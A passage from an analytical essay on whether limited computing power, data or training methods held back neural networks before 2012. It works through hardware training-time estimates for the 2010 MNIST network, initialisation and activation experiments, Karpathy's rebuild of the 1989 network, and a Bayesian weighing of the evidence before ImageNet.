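| 2009 | PC with a dual-core CPU | 14 | 5–10 days |
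| 2004 | PC at 3 GHz (estimate) | 2.5 | 4–8 weeks |
| 2001 | Intel Xeon, 2 GHz | 1.6 | 6–12 weeks |
| 1998 | Intel Pentium II Xeon, 450 MHz | 0.30 | 8–16 months |
| 1998 | SGI Origin 2000 server, 16 processors | 3.1 | 3–7 weeks |
| 1991 | Cray Y-MP supercomputer, 8 processors | 2.1 | 5–10 weeks |
| 1991 | IBM RS/6000-550 workstation | 0.070 | 3–6 years |
| 1991 | PC with a 33 MHz 486 | 0.0014 | 140–280 years |

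Dongarra warned that his tables "should not be taken too seriously". His speeds are mostly for 64-bit numbers, while 32 bits are enough for training. The Xeon could process twice as many numbers at a time in 32 bits, so the times for 2001 and 2004 may be up to twice as long as they should be. But the table leaves out the deformations, which would add roughly 30% to the times if they slowed down in proportion. The 2004 estimate is consistent with Steinkraus and colleagues' results from 2005, which imply about 0.9 billion operations a second for a tuned CPU program. They used online training, so one would expect a lower speed.

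By 2004, a single PC could have trained the network in one or two months. The training method dated from the 1980s, and Simard and colleagues had published the elastic deformations in 2003. Yet nobody published the result until 2010. The speed of available machines cannot fully explain that delay of about six years.

A less ambitious goal would have been within reach even earlier. The 12-million-weight network got below 1% error within 20 to 30 epochs, and 30 epochs take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would have taken five days on the 1998 PC and about three weeks on the 1991 workstation. The smallest of the five networks, which reached 0.49% error, took at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations in total, or about three months on the 1998 PC. The MLP with 1,000 hidden units that LeCun and Cortes list for 1998 misclassified 3.8% of the digits, even when trained on distorted images. A PC of the time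 could have closed much of that gap if someone had thought of elastic deformations and been willing to leave the machine running. However, the mini-batch assumption is weakest for the 30-epoch figure, because large batches do the most harm early in training.

For 1991, the answer depends almost entirely on the machine. The workstation was about 50 times faster than the 486 PC, and the supercomputer was 30 times faster than the workstation. The full training run was not feasible on the 486. Better code might have made it somewhat faster, since tuned code on larger problems ran about three times faster than unmodified code on both the workstation and the Pentium II Xeon. But even with a tenfold gain, the run would have taken 14 years or more.

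### Were computers 60,000 times faster?

In their 2012 report, Cireşan and colleagues responded to the belief that deep networks are hard to train by standard gradient descent. They wrote that computers had become fast enough for it, "more than 60000 times faster than those of the early 90s". In a footnote, they name the two processors compared, a 33 MHz 486 from 1991 and Intel's i7-990X from 2011, without explaining the calculation.

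Dongarra's speeds can be used to check the claim. The i7-990X has six cores at 3.46 GHz, each able to do four 64-bit operations per clock tick, for a peak of 83 billion a second. The fastest 486 of this type in Dongarra's list reached 1.4 million. The ratio is about 59,000, so the claim is about right for these two chips. Clock speed accounts for a factor of 105 and the extra cores for a factor of six. The remaining factor of about 94 comes from doing more per tick, since the 486 needed around 24 ticks for one operation.

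However, the 60,000-fold figure compares the theoretical peak of the newer chip with the measured speed of an untuned program on the older one. A 2011 program that used one core and no special instructions would have shown a much smaller gain. The figure also depends on using a PC as the baseline. The i7-990X was only about 1,200 times faster than the IBM workstation and about 40 times faster than the Cray. The figure is therefore a better measure of progress in cheap desktop computers than of the change for a laboratory that already had good workstations.

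Cireşan and colleagues added that GPUs gave a further speed-up of 50 to 100 times over serial code. This cannot be multiplied by the factor of 60,000, which is for all six cores working at full speed, because serial code uses only one core. The product would make a GPU 3 to 6 million times faster than a 486, capable of 4 to 8 trillion operations a second. In their 2013 paper on training with clusters of GPUs, Coates and colleagues measured 1.2 trillion for matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580, the model that Cireşan and colleagues had used for traffic signs.

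The same confusion affects estimates for other networks. If a single core running at the Toronto rate were 60,000 times faster than a 486, one epoch of the Chinese-character network would have taken 90 years on a 486 in 1991. At the speed Dongarra lists for the 486, it would have taken about ten years. All 30 epochs of training would have taken nearly 300 years on the PC and about six years on the IBM workstation. Even with this correction, a 1991 PC clearly could not have trained the network.

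### Splitting the work across many machines

A group without a fast machine might have combined many slow ones. Cireşan and colleagues rejected this because of the delays in sending data between computers. Their objection was reasonable for online training, which updates all 12 million weights after each digit and uses the new values for the next. Two machines working on different digits would have to exchange 48 megabytes of changes after each one. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending one gigabyte over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds. At that rate, 48 megabytes would take about 0.4 seconds, while the GPU processed a digit in 2.4 milliseconds.

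The alternative is to give each machine some of the units in every layer. The machines then exchange the units' outputs and error signals, only about 60 kilobytes per digit, instead of the weights. But they have to wait for one another about ten times per digit, because each layer needs the results of the one before. If each exchange took a tenth of a millisecond, the delays would add about one millisecond per digit, which is small compared with the roughly 100 milliseconds the CPU program took but large compared with the GPU's 2.4 milliseconds. A small cluster could therefore have beaten a single CPU, though probably not the GPU, and would have needed a good deal of programming.

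Google showed how far the cluster route could go. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in three days. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled frames, each taken from a different YouTube video. The researchers made three choices that reduced the need for communication:

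- Each unit saw only a small region of the layer below. The machines that shared one copy of the network, 169 of them, therefore mostly needed results from neighbouring parts of the image.
- Each copy processed 100 images before sending its changes.
- Five copies trained in parallel without waiting for one another, using DistBelief, as in Google's speech work.

None of this would have suited the fully connected digit network, which was trained online. Ordinary processors could train a network 80 times larger, but only after the researchers adapted both the network and the training method to the cluster.

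Le and colleagues also gave some of the clearest testimony that computing power had held the field back. They noted that researchers typically shrink their datasets and networks to keep training times practical, and conjectured that this partly explained why earlier networks had learned only simple features such as edges. One unit in their own network learned to distinguish faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, although the training images had no labels showing which contained faces. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%.

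The experiments by Le and colleagues support the conjecture only in part. They gave several rival methods the same 1,000 machines for three days, so computation was roughly equal while the designs differed. On faces, two simpler deep networks scored 72.3% and 70.9%, and K-means clustering scored 72.5%, although it worked on smaller images to save computation. The design of their own network therefore added about nine percentage points on the same hardware. Varying the number of maps in that network between six and ten changed its accuracy only slightly. They did not train the same network with far less computation, which would have tested the conjecture directly.

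A year later, Coates and colleagues trained networks of this size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Google's cluster had more than 1,300 CPU cores for each of these GPUs, but chip speed explains only part of that ratio. With well-optimised code, each GPU could do about a trillion operations a second, equal to 110 cores at the Toronto rate. By that measure, Google's cluster had about 12 times the arithmetic capacity of the 12 GPUs. It must have lost much of this to communication and other overheads, and Le and colleagues explain that some cores in each machine only read or sent data.

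The GPU cluster needed special equipment and programming too. Its machines communicated over InfiniBand, a network link that could carry a gigabyte in about a seventh of a second instead of eight seconds. Coates and colleagues' first GPU program for the main calculation reached only 300 billion operations a second. They raised this to between 700 and 900 billion by changing the neural network slightly so that blocks of units shared the same inputs, which let the program use ordinary matrix multiplication.

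Coates and colleagues also used this system to test whether a much larger network would do better. Their network with 1.8 billion weights had a unit that recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy. One with 11.2 billion weights, trained on 16 machines, reached 86.5%, and it was also worse at recognising upper bodies (74.5% compared with 80.2%) and cats (69.4% compared with 73.0%). They found this surprising. Changes to the larger network and substantial tuning improved its scores only slightly, and they suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Its design still differed little from that of Google's network, so the result does not prove that size had stopped helping, but it does show that a group could remove the limit on computation without any immediate gain.

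### Three kinds of shortage

People who say that researchers lacked computing power may mean that no machine could do the job, that no ordinary research group could pay for it, or that one successful run was possible but a whole project was not. Whether they are right about the digit network depends on which they mean.

From about 1991, a Cray could have trained the digit network in five to ten weeks, so hardware did not rule it out. This estimate considers only the arithmetic, and assumes that someone had exclusive use of the supercomputer for that long and already knew the right settings.

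Cost was a much tighter limit, and it lasted far longer for some networks than for others. A group was unlikely to get months of supercomputer time for digit recognition, so in practice it had to use workstations and PCs. By about 2004, anyone with a PC could afford to train the digit network. As Coates and colleagues pointed out, the billion-weight network was still far too expensive for most groups in 2012, before GPUs made it cheaper.

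The limit on the number of attempts lasted longest. The five digit-recognition networks took 357 hours of GPU time in total, or 15 days. By the same calculation as in the table, they would have taken two to five weeks on the 2009 PC, three to six months on the 2004 PC and two to four years on the 1998 one. These estimates exclude the earlier experiments with small networks, which Cireşan and colleagues used to choose the strength of the deformations.

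Several PCs could have shared this work without a cluster's communication problems, since separate networks exchange nothing during training. A department with five idle PCs in 2004 could have trained all five networks in the time the largest one took. Sharing does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. In a year, a researcher could have trained between 6 and 13 full-sized networks one after another on the 2004 PC, compared with about 75 on the GPU.

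Slow experiments also discourage people from testing ideas they expect to fail. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published results for really big MLPs on MNIST, and their first answer was that deep ones did not seem to work better than shallow ones. Someone who believed that in 2004 had little reason to tie up a computer for two months to check, while a five-day run on a graphics card risked much less time. This is an inference about motives that the published papers cannot confirm. But it would explain why the result came six years after an ordinary PC could have produced it, with slow machines and mistaken expectations both contributing to the delay.

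## Data, training methods and design as rival explanations

An ordinary PC of 2004 could have trained the record-setting digit-recognition network only if its owner had chosen suitable starting weights and activation function and a good way to deform the digit images. Any of these choices, or the supply of labelled data, might be what really changed between the early 1990s and 2010. The claim that computing power was the bottleneck fails if one of these factors could have brought most of the progress on old hardware, and the claim that more computing power was sufficient fails if one of them was indispensable and newer than the early 1990s.

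### What the researchers themselves blamed

In a 2012 online lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto said that computers in the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that the deep networks of the time were too small, and that their initial weights were typically so low that the gradients died out. He called these problems "a practical limitation not a theoretical one". Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines (SVMs), had seen it differently, betting in 1995 that nobody would still be using big back-propagation networks by 2005.

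Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo quote a later version of Hinton's list: the data were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had initialised the weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong type of non-linearity (activation curve). The factor for data is ten times larger than in the earlier version and the factor for computers a thousand times larger, so neither can be a measurement of what the networks of the 1990s lacked. In the abstract of another talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton blamed the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of optimisation, without mentioning computing speed, and proposed pre-training as the solution to both.

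Schmidhuber instead emphasized hardware. One section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) is titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", although the next is a reminder not to neglect theory. Each man's account suits his own work, since Hinton's group had introduced pre-training and Schmidhuber's had set records without it on fast GPUs. Experiments that hold network size fixed are better evidence than either account.

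### Initial weights and activation curves

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why back-propagation worked so badly in deep multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that started from random weights. Part of their answer is a short calculation. Suppose that at the start every unit is on the steep middle part of its curve, where the slope is 1. A unit adds up n products of an input and an independent random weight, so the variance of its output is n × Var(W) times the variance of its inputs. After several layers these factors multiply:

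Var(zᵢ) = Var(x) · Πₖ nₖ Var(Wₖ)

Here zᵢ is the input to layer i, and the product runs over the layers below it. The error signal follows the same rule on its way down, with the width of the layer above in place of the width of the layer below. To keep both signals at a constant size, the weights between layers i and i+1 would have to satisfy

nᵢ Var(Wᵢ) = 1 and nᵢ₊₁ Var(Wᵢ) = 1

Both conditions can hold only if the two layers have the same width, so Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise Var(Wᵢ) = 2/(nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁). They obtained this variance by drawing each weight uniformly from the range ±√6/√(nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁).

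At the time, initial weights were usually drawn from the range ±1/√n. Numbers spread evenly over ±a have a variance of a²/3, so n Var(W) = 1/3, and the variance of the error signal falls to a third at every layer. In a network with five hidden layers, the signal's standard deviation falls to about a ninth between the top hidden layer and the bottom one.

The damage was subtler than that figure suggests. The change to a weight depends on the error signal above it multiplied by the input below it. The error signal shrinks as it passes down through the layers and the input shrinks as it passes up, so at the start of training the changes were about equally large in every layer. A higher learning rate could have made up for their small size. But as training went on, the changes came to differ in size from layer to layer, especially with the usual starting weights, and no single learning rate suited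 every layer.

Glorot and Bengio tested this on MLPs with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In one task, the networks had to sort images of one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms and ellipses) into nine classes. A program could draw as many images as needed, so a shortage of examples could not explain failure. The table gives test errors.

| Curve and initial weights | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
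|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% |
| Tanh, rescaled weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |

Guessing among nine equally common classes would give an error of about 89%, so the logistic network had learned almost nothing about shapes. It did not lack computation, since Glorot and Bengio compared learning rates after 5 million updates of ten images each. For a network of this size, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, between an eighth and a quarter of the number used to train the record digit network.

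They also explained why the logistic networks trained badly. Early in training, the lower layers produce nothing useful for prediction, so back-propagation reduces their influence by pushing the outputs of the top hidden units towards zero. A tanh unit outputs zero at the middle of its curve, where error signals pass easily, but a logistic unit approaches zero only at the flat end of its curve, where they barely pass. Cireşan and colleagues had asked whether deep MLPs really fail or only need more training time, and for logistic units the answer depended on depth. With four hidden layers, the top layer moved off the flat part of the curve after about 100 epochs, though the network still ended up worse than the tanh ones. With five, the top layer stayed there throughout training.

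The same choices mattered much less on digits. Rescaling the weights of the tanh network prevented 12 errors in 10,000, whereas deforming the training digits had prevented more than 100 in the small IDSIA networks.

Cireşan and colleagues kept to their scaled tanh curve and an initial weight range of ±0.05 for the digit and traffic-sign networks, but Glorot and Bengio's formula gives almost the same range, ±0.055, between two layers of 1,000 units. In the record MLP, whose layers had different widths, a similar calculation suggests that the error signal grew by about half between the top hidden layer and the bottom one, which is harmless. The group had met the condition that Glorot and Bengio described two months later, whether by calculation or by luck.

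Good settings were available early, since the network that LeCun and colleagues trained on postal codes in 1989 already used tanh. But researchers did not understand how much the settings mattered in deep networks. On a task like the shapes, a fast computer would have been nearly useless to someone who kept using the logistic curve.

### Rectified units and better optimisers

A rectified unit outputs max(0, x). When it is active its slope is 1, so it does not weaken the error signal. In 2009, Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and two colleagues had used a related idea in convolutional networks, taking the absolute value of tanh. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) compared rectified and tanh units in multilayer perceptrons of the same size, with and without pre-training. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except those trained on images of toys, which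 had two larger layers.

| Task | Tanh | Rectified | Tanh, pre-trained | Rectified, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.57% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 52.62% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 49.96% |
| Distorted characters, 62 classes | 36.46% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 32.86% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 19.29% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 16.46% |

Without pre-training, networks with rectified units made 3% to 15% fewer errors. Glorot and colleagues also flipped the sign of half the units' outputs to keep the average near zero, so the activation function was not quite the only change. Rectified units also need less computation, since they use no exponential function and most of them output zero for any given image.

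Pre-training made no real difference to the rectified networks on the two largest datasets. It helped a great deal when Glorot and colleagues used only part of the labelled images of toys, but the benefit shrank as they added labels. A better training method and more labelled data could therefore substitute for each other. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in November 2011, Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) also mentioned recent results suggesting that pre-training brought little improvement, though their own best system still used it.

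Network design affected accuracy on photographs much more than the choice of unit did. The rectified MLP misclassified 50.86% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the convolutional network that Cireşan and colleagues trained on unaltered photographs, with ordinary scaled tanh units, misclassified 28.87%.

A better optimiser was another alternative to pre-training. In 2010 James Martens trained deep autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, from random weights, and got better results than Hinton's group had published with pre-training. His method uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Glorot and Bengio also used estimates of curvature, to set a separate learning rate for each weight. This helped their tanh networks, but less than rescaling the initial weights did. Martens's method takes much more arithmetic per step than plain back-propagation, so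 a fast machine made it easier to use.

### The supply of labelled examples

The largest labelled collections grew enormously between 1989 and 2011, but the growth was uneven.

| Year | Collection | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Digits from postal codes | 7,291 |
| 1998 | MNIST digits | 60,000 |
| 2009 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 |
| 2011 | Traffic signs, online stage | 26,640 |
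| 2011 | Chinese characters | 938,679 |
| 2011 | Telephone speech, 309 hours | 111 million frames |

Hinton's description of earlier datasets as "hundreds of times too small" fits Chinese characters, where the collection had about 130 times as many images as the earlier set of postal digits. It does not fit the other image collections, two of which were smaller than MNIST. MNIST did not change between 1998 and 2010, so new labels cannot explain the progress on it. Nor can they explain the results on Latin letters, where Cireşan and colleagues cut the best published error rates by a third or more in 2012 on a collection that dates from 1995.

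For photographs of objects, though, labels were a serious limit. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, told an audience that supervised convolutional networks worked very well for handwriting, faces and objects, provided there were few classes of object and many training examples. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009) showed that they did badly on Caltech-101, which had 101 categories and only 30 training images in each. Cireşan and colleagues likewise wrote that their successful networks needed no pre-training "given enough labeled data".

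Extra computation helps little without extra examples. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, more training mostly fits it to coincidences in those images, such as a smudge that appears on several 4s. A larger network can fit more of these coincidences.

On the shapes task, Glorot and Bengio's best tanh network had an error rate of 50.47% when it trained on a fixed set of 100,000 images and 15.60% when every image was new. Only the supply of images changed; the network, activation curve and initial weights stayed the same. An SVM trained on the fixed set misclassified 59.47%. A network can use an endless supply of images, however, only if the computer can process them.

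Extra examples helped other methods too. According to LeCun's 2008 figures, adding distorted training digits lowered the best SVM error on MNIST from 1.40% to 0.67%, and the best convolutional network error from 0.62% to 0.40%. The SVM did about as well as the IDSIA group's small MLPs, which averaged 0.69% with deformed digits, so the improvement to about 0.7% was not specific to neural networks. Reaching 0.35% took a much larger MLP and a graphics card, or a convolutional network.

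In speech recognition, a deep network trained on 309 hours of telephone calls at least matched a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) trained on 2,000 hours, so the better method was worth roughly six and a half times as much data. The gain was smaller with less data. Lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, include a test with 50 hours of broadcast news in which a deep network made only 7% fewer errors than a GMM trained on the same recordings, compared with 32% fewer on the 309 hours of calls. The tasks and laboratories differ, so this is only weak evidence that the better method needed plenty of data to show its advantage.

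### A network from 1989 with the methods of 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun and colleagues' 1989 postal-code network, a small convolutional network with 9,760 weights, and then improved it step by step. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images no longer exist, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in 1989. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

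| Change | Passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| Modern output layer and error function | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% |
| Newer optimiser (AdamW) | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off random units during training, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples.

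The first change, a better error function, led to overfitting. The network learned every training digit, but its test error rose slightly. Karpathy also trained the original network for more passes, which made no substantial difference. With 7,291 digits and the methods of 1989, a faster computer would only have shortened this network's training, though he did not test a larger network.

The new methods, by contrast, would have been practical in 1989. They would have lengthened training from three days to nearly twelve and cut the error rate by about 60%. This is one of the clearest cases against the bottleneck claim, because ideas alone could have brought a large gain on the old machine. However, some of the ideas, such as dropout and AdamW, came after 2011. The largest single improvement came from shifting the images, which researchers were already doing in the 1990s.

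Karpathy then went back to the original methods and trained the network on 50,000 digits instead. The test error fell from 4.09% to 2.74%. He ran 100 passes, so the network was shown a digit 5 million times, compared with about 168,000 times in 1989. This training would have taken around three months on the old workstation. The gain from more data therefore also required thirty times as much computation. With the new methods and the larger set together, the error was 1.25%.

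These results come from single runs on a small test set, and Karpathy saw the test score after each change. The gap between 1.59% and 1.25% is only about seven misclassified digits and could be due to chance, but the larger drops in error are reliable.

### Measuring methods in units of computation

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation more systematically in recent language models. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that put the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000. Another estimated a gain of 44 for image recognition between 2012 and 2019.

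Gundlach and colleagues assumed that if an old method needs C operations to reach a given result, a new one needs C/f(C), where the gain f may rise or fall as C grows. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured gain from the combined improvements was only 7.9-fold.

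Replacing Long Short-Term Memory with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 8 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the methods they considered. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes that helped more at larger scales, the Transformer and a better balance between network size and amount of data.

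The extrapolation is long, since their models had at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the fitted slopes. They did not experiment with different training data. They also warn that better settings might narrow the gap, as later work did for one optimiser that had seemed clearly inferior.

The multipliers don't apply to 2010, because they describe later methods applied to text, but two other findings probably do. Gains overlap, so adding up the gains listed for individual improvements will usually overstate the total. A small test can also hide the value of a method that works best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computation can therefore delay the discovery of good ideas as well as their use. That fits the history of deep MLPs, which for years looked no better than shallow ones when researchers tested them on small machines and fixed sets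 of images.

The smallest runs in their scaling fits took about 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the total for the digit network of 2010. They estimate that at that scale a decade of better methods might have contributed a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they allow for a decade of better hardware. This gives the bottleneck claim only weak support, since the estimate concerns a different decade and a different task.

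The measure does not work for much of the research before 2012. It gives a multiplier only if the old method would reach the same result with enough computation. That is often a reasonable assumption for language models, because they learn from so much text. But more passes over the data did not close the gap for the 1989 network, and the five-layer logistic network stayed stuck on shapes despite an endless supply of them.

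### Why no cause has a fixed share

In Karpathy's figures, the credit given to data depends on whether the data or the methods are added first. New methods and more data together lowered the error from 4.09% to 1.25%, a drop of 2.84 points. The data account for 1.35 points (48% of the drop) if added first, but only 0.34 points (12%) if added after the methods. Both calculations are correct, and no further experiment would show which is the true share.

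The results of 2010 and 2011 have the same structure, with computation as a third factor. Deforming the digits gives a network tens of millions of different examples, but these help little if the computer can process only a fraction of them. Extra layers and units need varied examples to avoid overfitting and a suitable activation function to train at all. Searching through hundreds of designs is worthwhile only if each trial is quick. Without the graphics card, the deformations or the scaled tanh function, most of the large MLP's advantage disappears or becomes much harder to get. Nearly all the credit could be assigned to any one of them, so their shares would add up to far more than 100%.

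Some causes can also replace one another, which makes it even less meaningful to assign each a fixed percentage. On handwritten digits, networks that shared filters across the image reached about the same accuracy as an MLP with 12 million weights trained on a GPU. On CIFAR-10, a large set of features made by clustering image patches matched a deep network. The benefit of more computation therefore depended on whether anyone had already found a method that needed less of it.

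It is more useful to ask what a particular group could have done if only one factor had changed. A digit researcher in 1998 with a graphics card from 2010 would probably have reached an error rate of around 1% at best using an MLP and ordinary distortions, because elastic deformations did not exist yet. A researcher in 2010 limited to a 1998 PC could have used the later ideas to come close to the record with a small convolutional network. For digits, the ideas therefore mattered more than the hardware. For Chinese characters, however, a single training run of the 2011 network would have taken more than a year on that PC.

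## What could be concluded by the end of 2011, and the ImageNet test

Much of the evidence about what had held neural networks back appeared only after 2011, including the rebuilt 1989 network and Microsoft's training times for telephone speech. The results available by December 2011 included the digit record, the results on toys and small photographs, the contest wins in traffic signs and Chinese characters, and the large improvement on telephone speech. It was unclear whether networks would do as well on large, varied photographs. The 2012 ImageNet contest tested this.

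### What a sceptic could say

Most of the successes were on small, cropped images that each showed a single digit, sign or character. The CIFAR-10 photographs were less tidy but only 32 pixels wide. Methods that needed little computation had also done well. A linear classifier classified almost 96% of the traffic signs correctly, and on CIFAR-10 a one-layer method similar to clustering had overtaken the GPU-trained network.

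ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web, was a harder test. In 2010 its organisers began a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A system could give five labels per image, and its answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. This measure, called top-5 error, allows for photographs that show several things, such as a strawberry next to an apple.

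In ImageNet's 2010 results, a team from the company NEC and two American universities came first with an error of 28.2%, and the Xerox Research Centre Europe came second with 33.6%. Xerox won in 2011, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives 25.8% as the best error of those two years.

Both winners used hand-designed features and SVMs. LeCun (2013) summarised the usual object recogniser of 2006 to 2012 as a fixed stage, an unsupervised stage and a supervised stage. In the Xerox system, these worked roughly as follows:

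1. The program describes many small patches of the image with SIFT, a hand-designed feature that records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction.
2. A GMM, the kind of model used in speech recognisers, is the reference, fitted to patches from many images. The program records how the model would have to change to fit the patches of this particular image. The resulting list of numbers is called a Fisher vector.
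3. A linear SVM for each category learns from the labelled Fisher vectors.

Graphics cards also helped methods other than neural networks. The University of Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects trained its SVM on a GPU, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

Some researchers had doubts at the time. The December 2010 blog post *NIPS 2010* called the clustering result "the sanity check of deep methods that has been missing for too long" and said they had failed it. Honglak Lee, who had worked on the clustering method, told the blogger that deep learning should focus more on larger images and more complicated datasets. The blogger was unsure how deep networks would cope with such data and expected them to face much stronger competition there. In 2011 Coates and Ng wrote that it was "more important to choose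 a good encoder", the rule that turns a patch into features, than to spend resources on training.

In a 2011 blog post, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, Andrej Karpathy, who later rebuilt the 1989 network, expected the best program's accuracy of about 80% to be hard to beat and thought the limit might be 85 to 90%. He had labelled 400 of the photographs himself and got about 94% right. He thought the training set was too small to cover everything in the test set. By February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues had reached 88.8% by training on the same 50,000 photographs and distorted copies of them. In 2015, when the best systems were at 95%, Karpathy added a note calling his prediction "way off".

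The sceptic's weakest argument was based on the ImageNet results. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, so those contests did not show that one would lose. One 2010 team used a neural network to compress its hand-designed features, and its error was 98.8%, when guessing would give 99.5%. That result is almost no evidence of how well networks trained directly on the photographs would do.

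### What a proponent could say

Back-propagation had produced winning systems for digits, traffic signs, Chinese characters and telephone speech, with little specialist knowledge of each task built into the networks. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in March 2010 that their approach "obviously holds great promise for many visual and other pattern recognition problems". By January 2011, they thought their convolutional networks might be "the best adaptive image recognizers", provided there were enough labelled images. They described the large networks needed for good results as "computationally prohibitive on CPUs, but feasible on current GPUs".

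The speech result was especially relevant to photographs. LeCun's slides show that the standard speech recogniser had the same three stages as the object recogniser, with hand-designed features, a GMM and a trained classifier. A deep network had just beaten a mature system of that kind by a wide margin, so an observer in 2011 could reasonably have suspected that one could beat the object recogniser too.

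The evidence that networks kept improving as they were made larger was more mixed. The digit networks had improved up to the largest size tried, but the CIFAR-10 networks had stopped improving at 300 maps per layer, and widening the first speech networks had made no real difference.

Oddly, Coates and colleagues, the researchers behind the clustering method, were among the strongest supporters of large networks. They wrote that the number of hidden units might matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth of the network. In another 2011 paper, Coates and Ng attributed the high performance of recent deep learning systems to "extremely large architectures with many features". The two sides disagreed more about depth and training than about whether extra computation helped.

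### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these results. Take two hypotheses. If networks were "starved", a lack of computation was the main thing holding them back. If they were "limited", they had a weakness in principle, as Geman and colleagues had argued, and faster machines would help only on fairly simple tasks. The odds between the two change as follows:

new odds = old odds × Πᵢ P(resultᵢ | starved) / P(resultᵢ | limited)

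The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

| Result known by December 2011 | Probability if starved | Probability if limited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit record with a plain network | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Win in the traffic-sign contest | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Win in the Chinese-character contest | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Clustering overtakes the deep network on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
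| A third fewer errors on telephone speech | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| No deep network entered in the ImageNet contests | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Speech has the highest ratio because the GMM system was a strong, well-tuned baseline and the task was not simple. The lack of neural network entries in the ImageNet competition counts slightly against the hypothesis that the field was starved of computing power, since researchers who expected to win might well have entered.

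The product of the likelihood ratios is 10. Someone who started with a 25% probability that a lack of computing power had held neural networks back (odds of 1 to 3) would end with a probability of 77% (odds of 10 to 3).

That is too high, because multiplying the ratios treats the results as independent. The first three came from the same team, which used similar settings, GPU programming and distorted training images each time. Suppose the team either had a recipe that suited small images of single symbols or did not. With the recipe, each win had a probability of 0.9, and without it, 0.1. Suppose also that the probability of having such a recipe was 0.75 if networks were starved and 0.375 if they were limited. The probability of any one win is then the figure in the table:

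P(win | starved) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(win | limited) = 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.40

For all three wins together, the sums are different:

P(three wins | starved) = 0.75 × 0.9³ + 0.25 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.547

P(three wins | limited) = 0.375 × 0.9³ + 0.625 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.274

Together, the three wins give a ratio of 2.0, whereas multiplying their separate ratios gives 5.4. After the first win, an observer already has good reason to think the recipe works, so later wins on similar images are less surprising under either hypothesis. The ratio cannot exceed 0.75/0.375 = 2, however many such wins follow. This correction lowers the total ratio from 10 to 3.7, and the observer who started at 25% ends at 55%. The single speech result is now stronger evidence than the three wins combined, because it came from other laboratories and a very different task.

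Most of these results would have been about as likely if networks had been short of labelled data or good training methods instead of computing power. The Chinese-character and telephone-speech systems, for example, both trained on large labelled collections. The evidence of 2011 therefore made it less plausible that networks were limited in principle, but it did much less to show which shortage had held them back.

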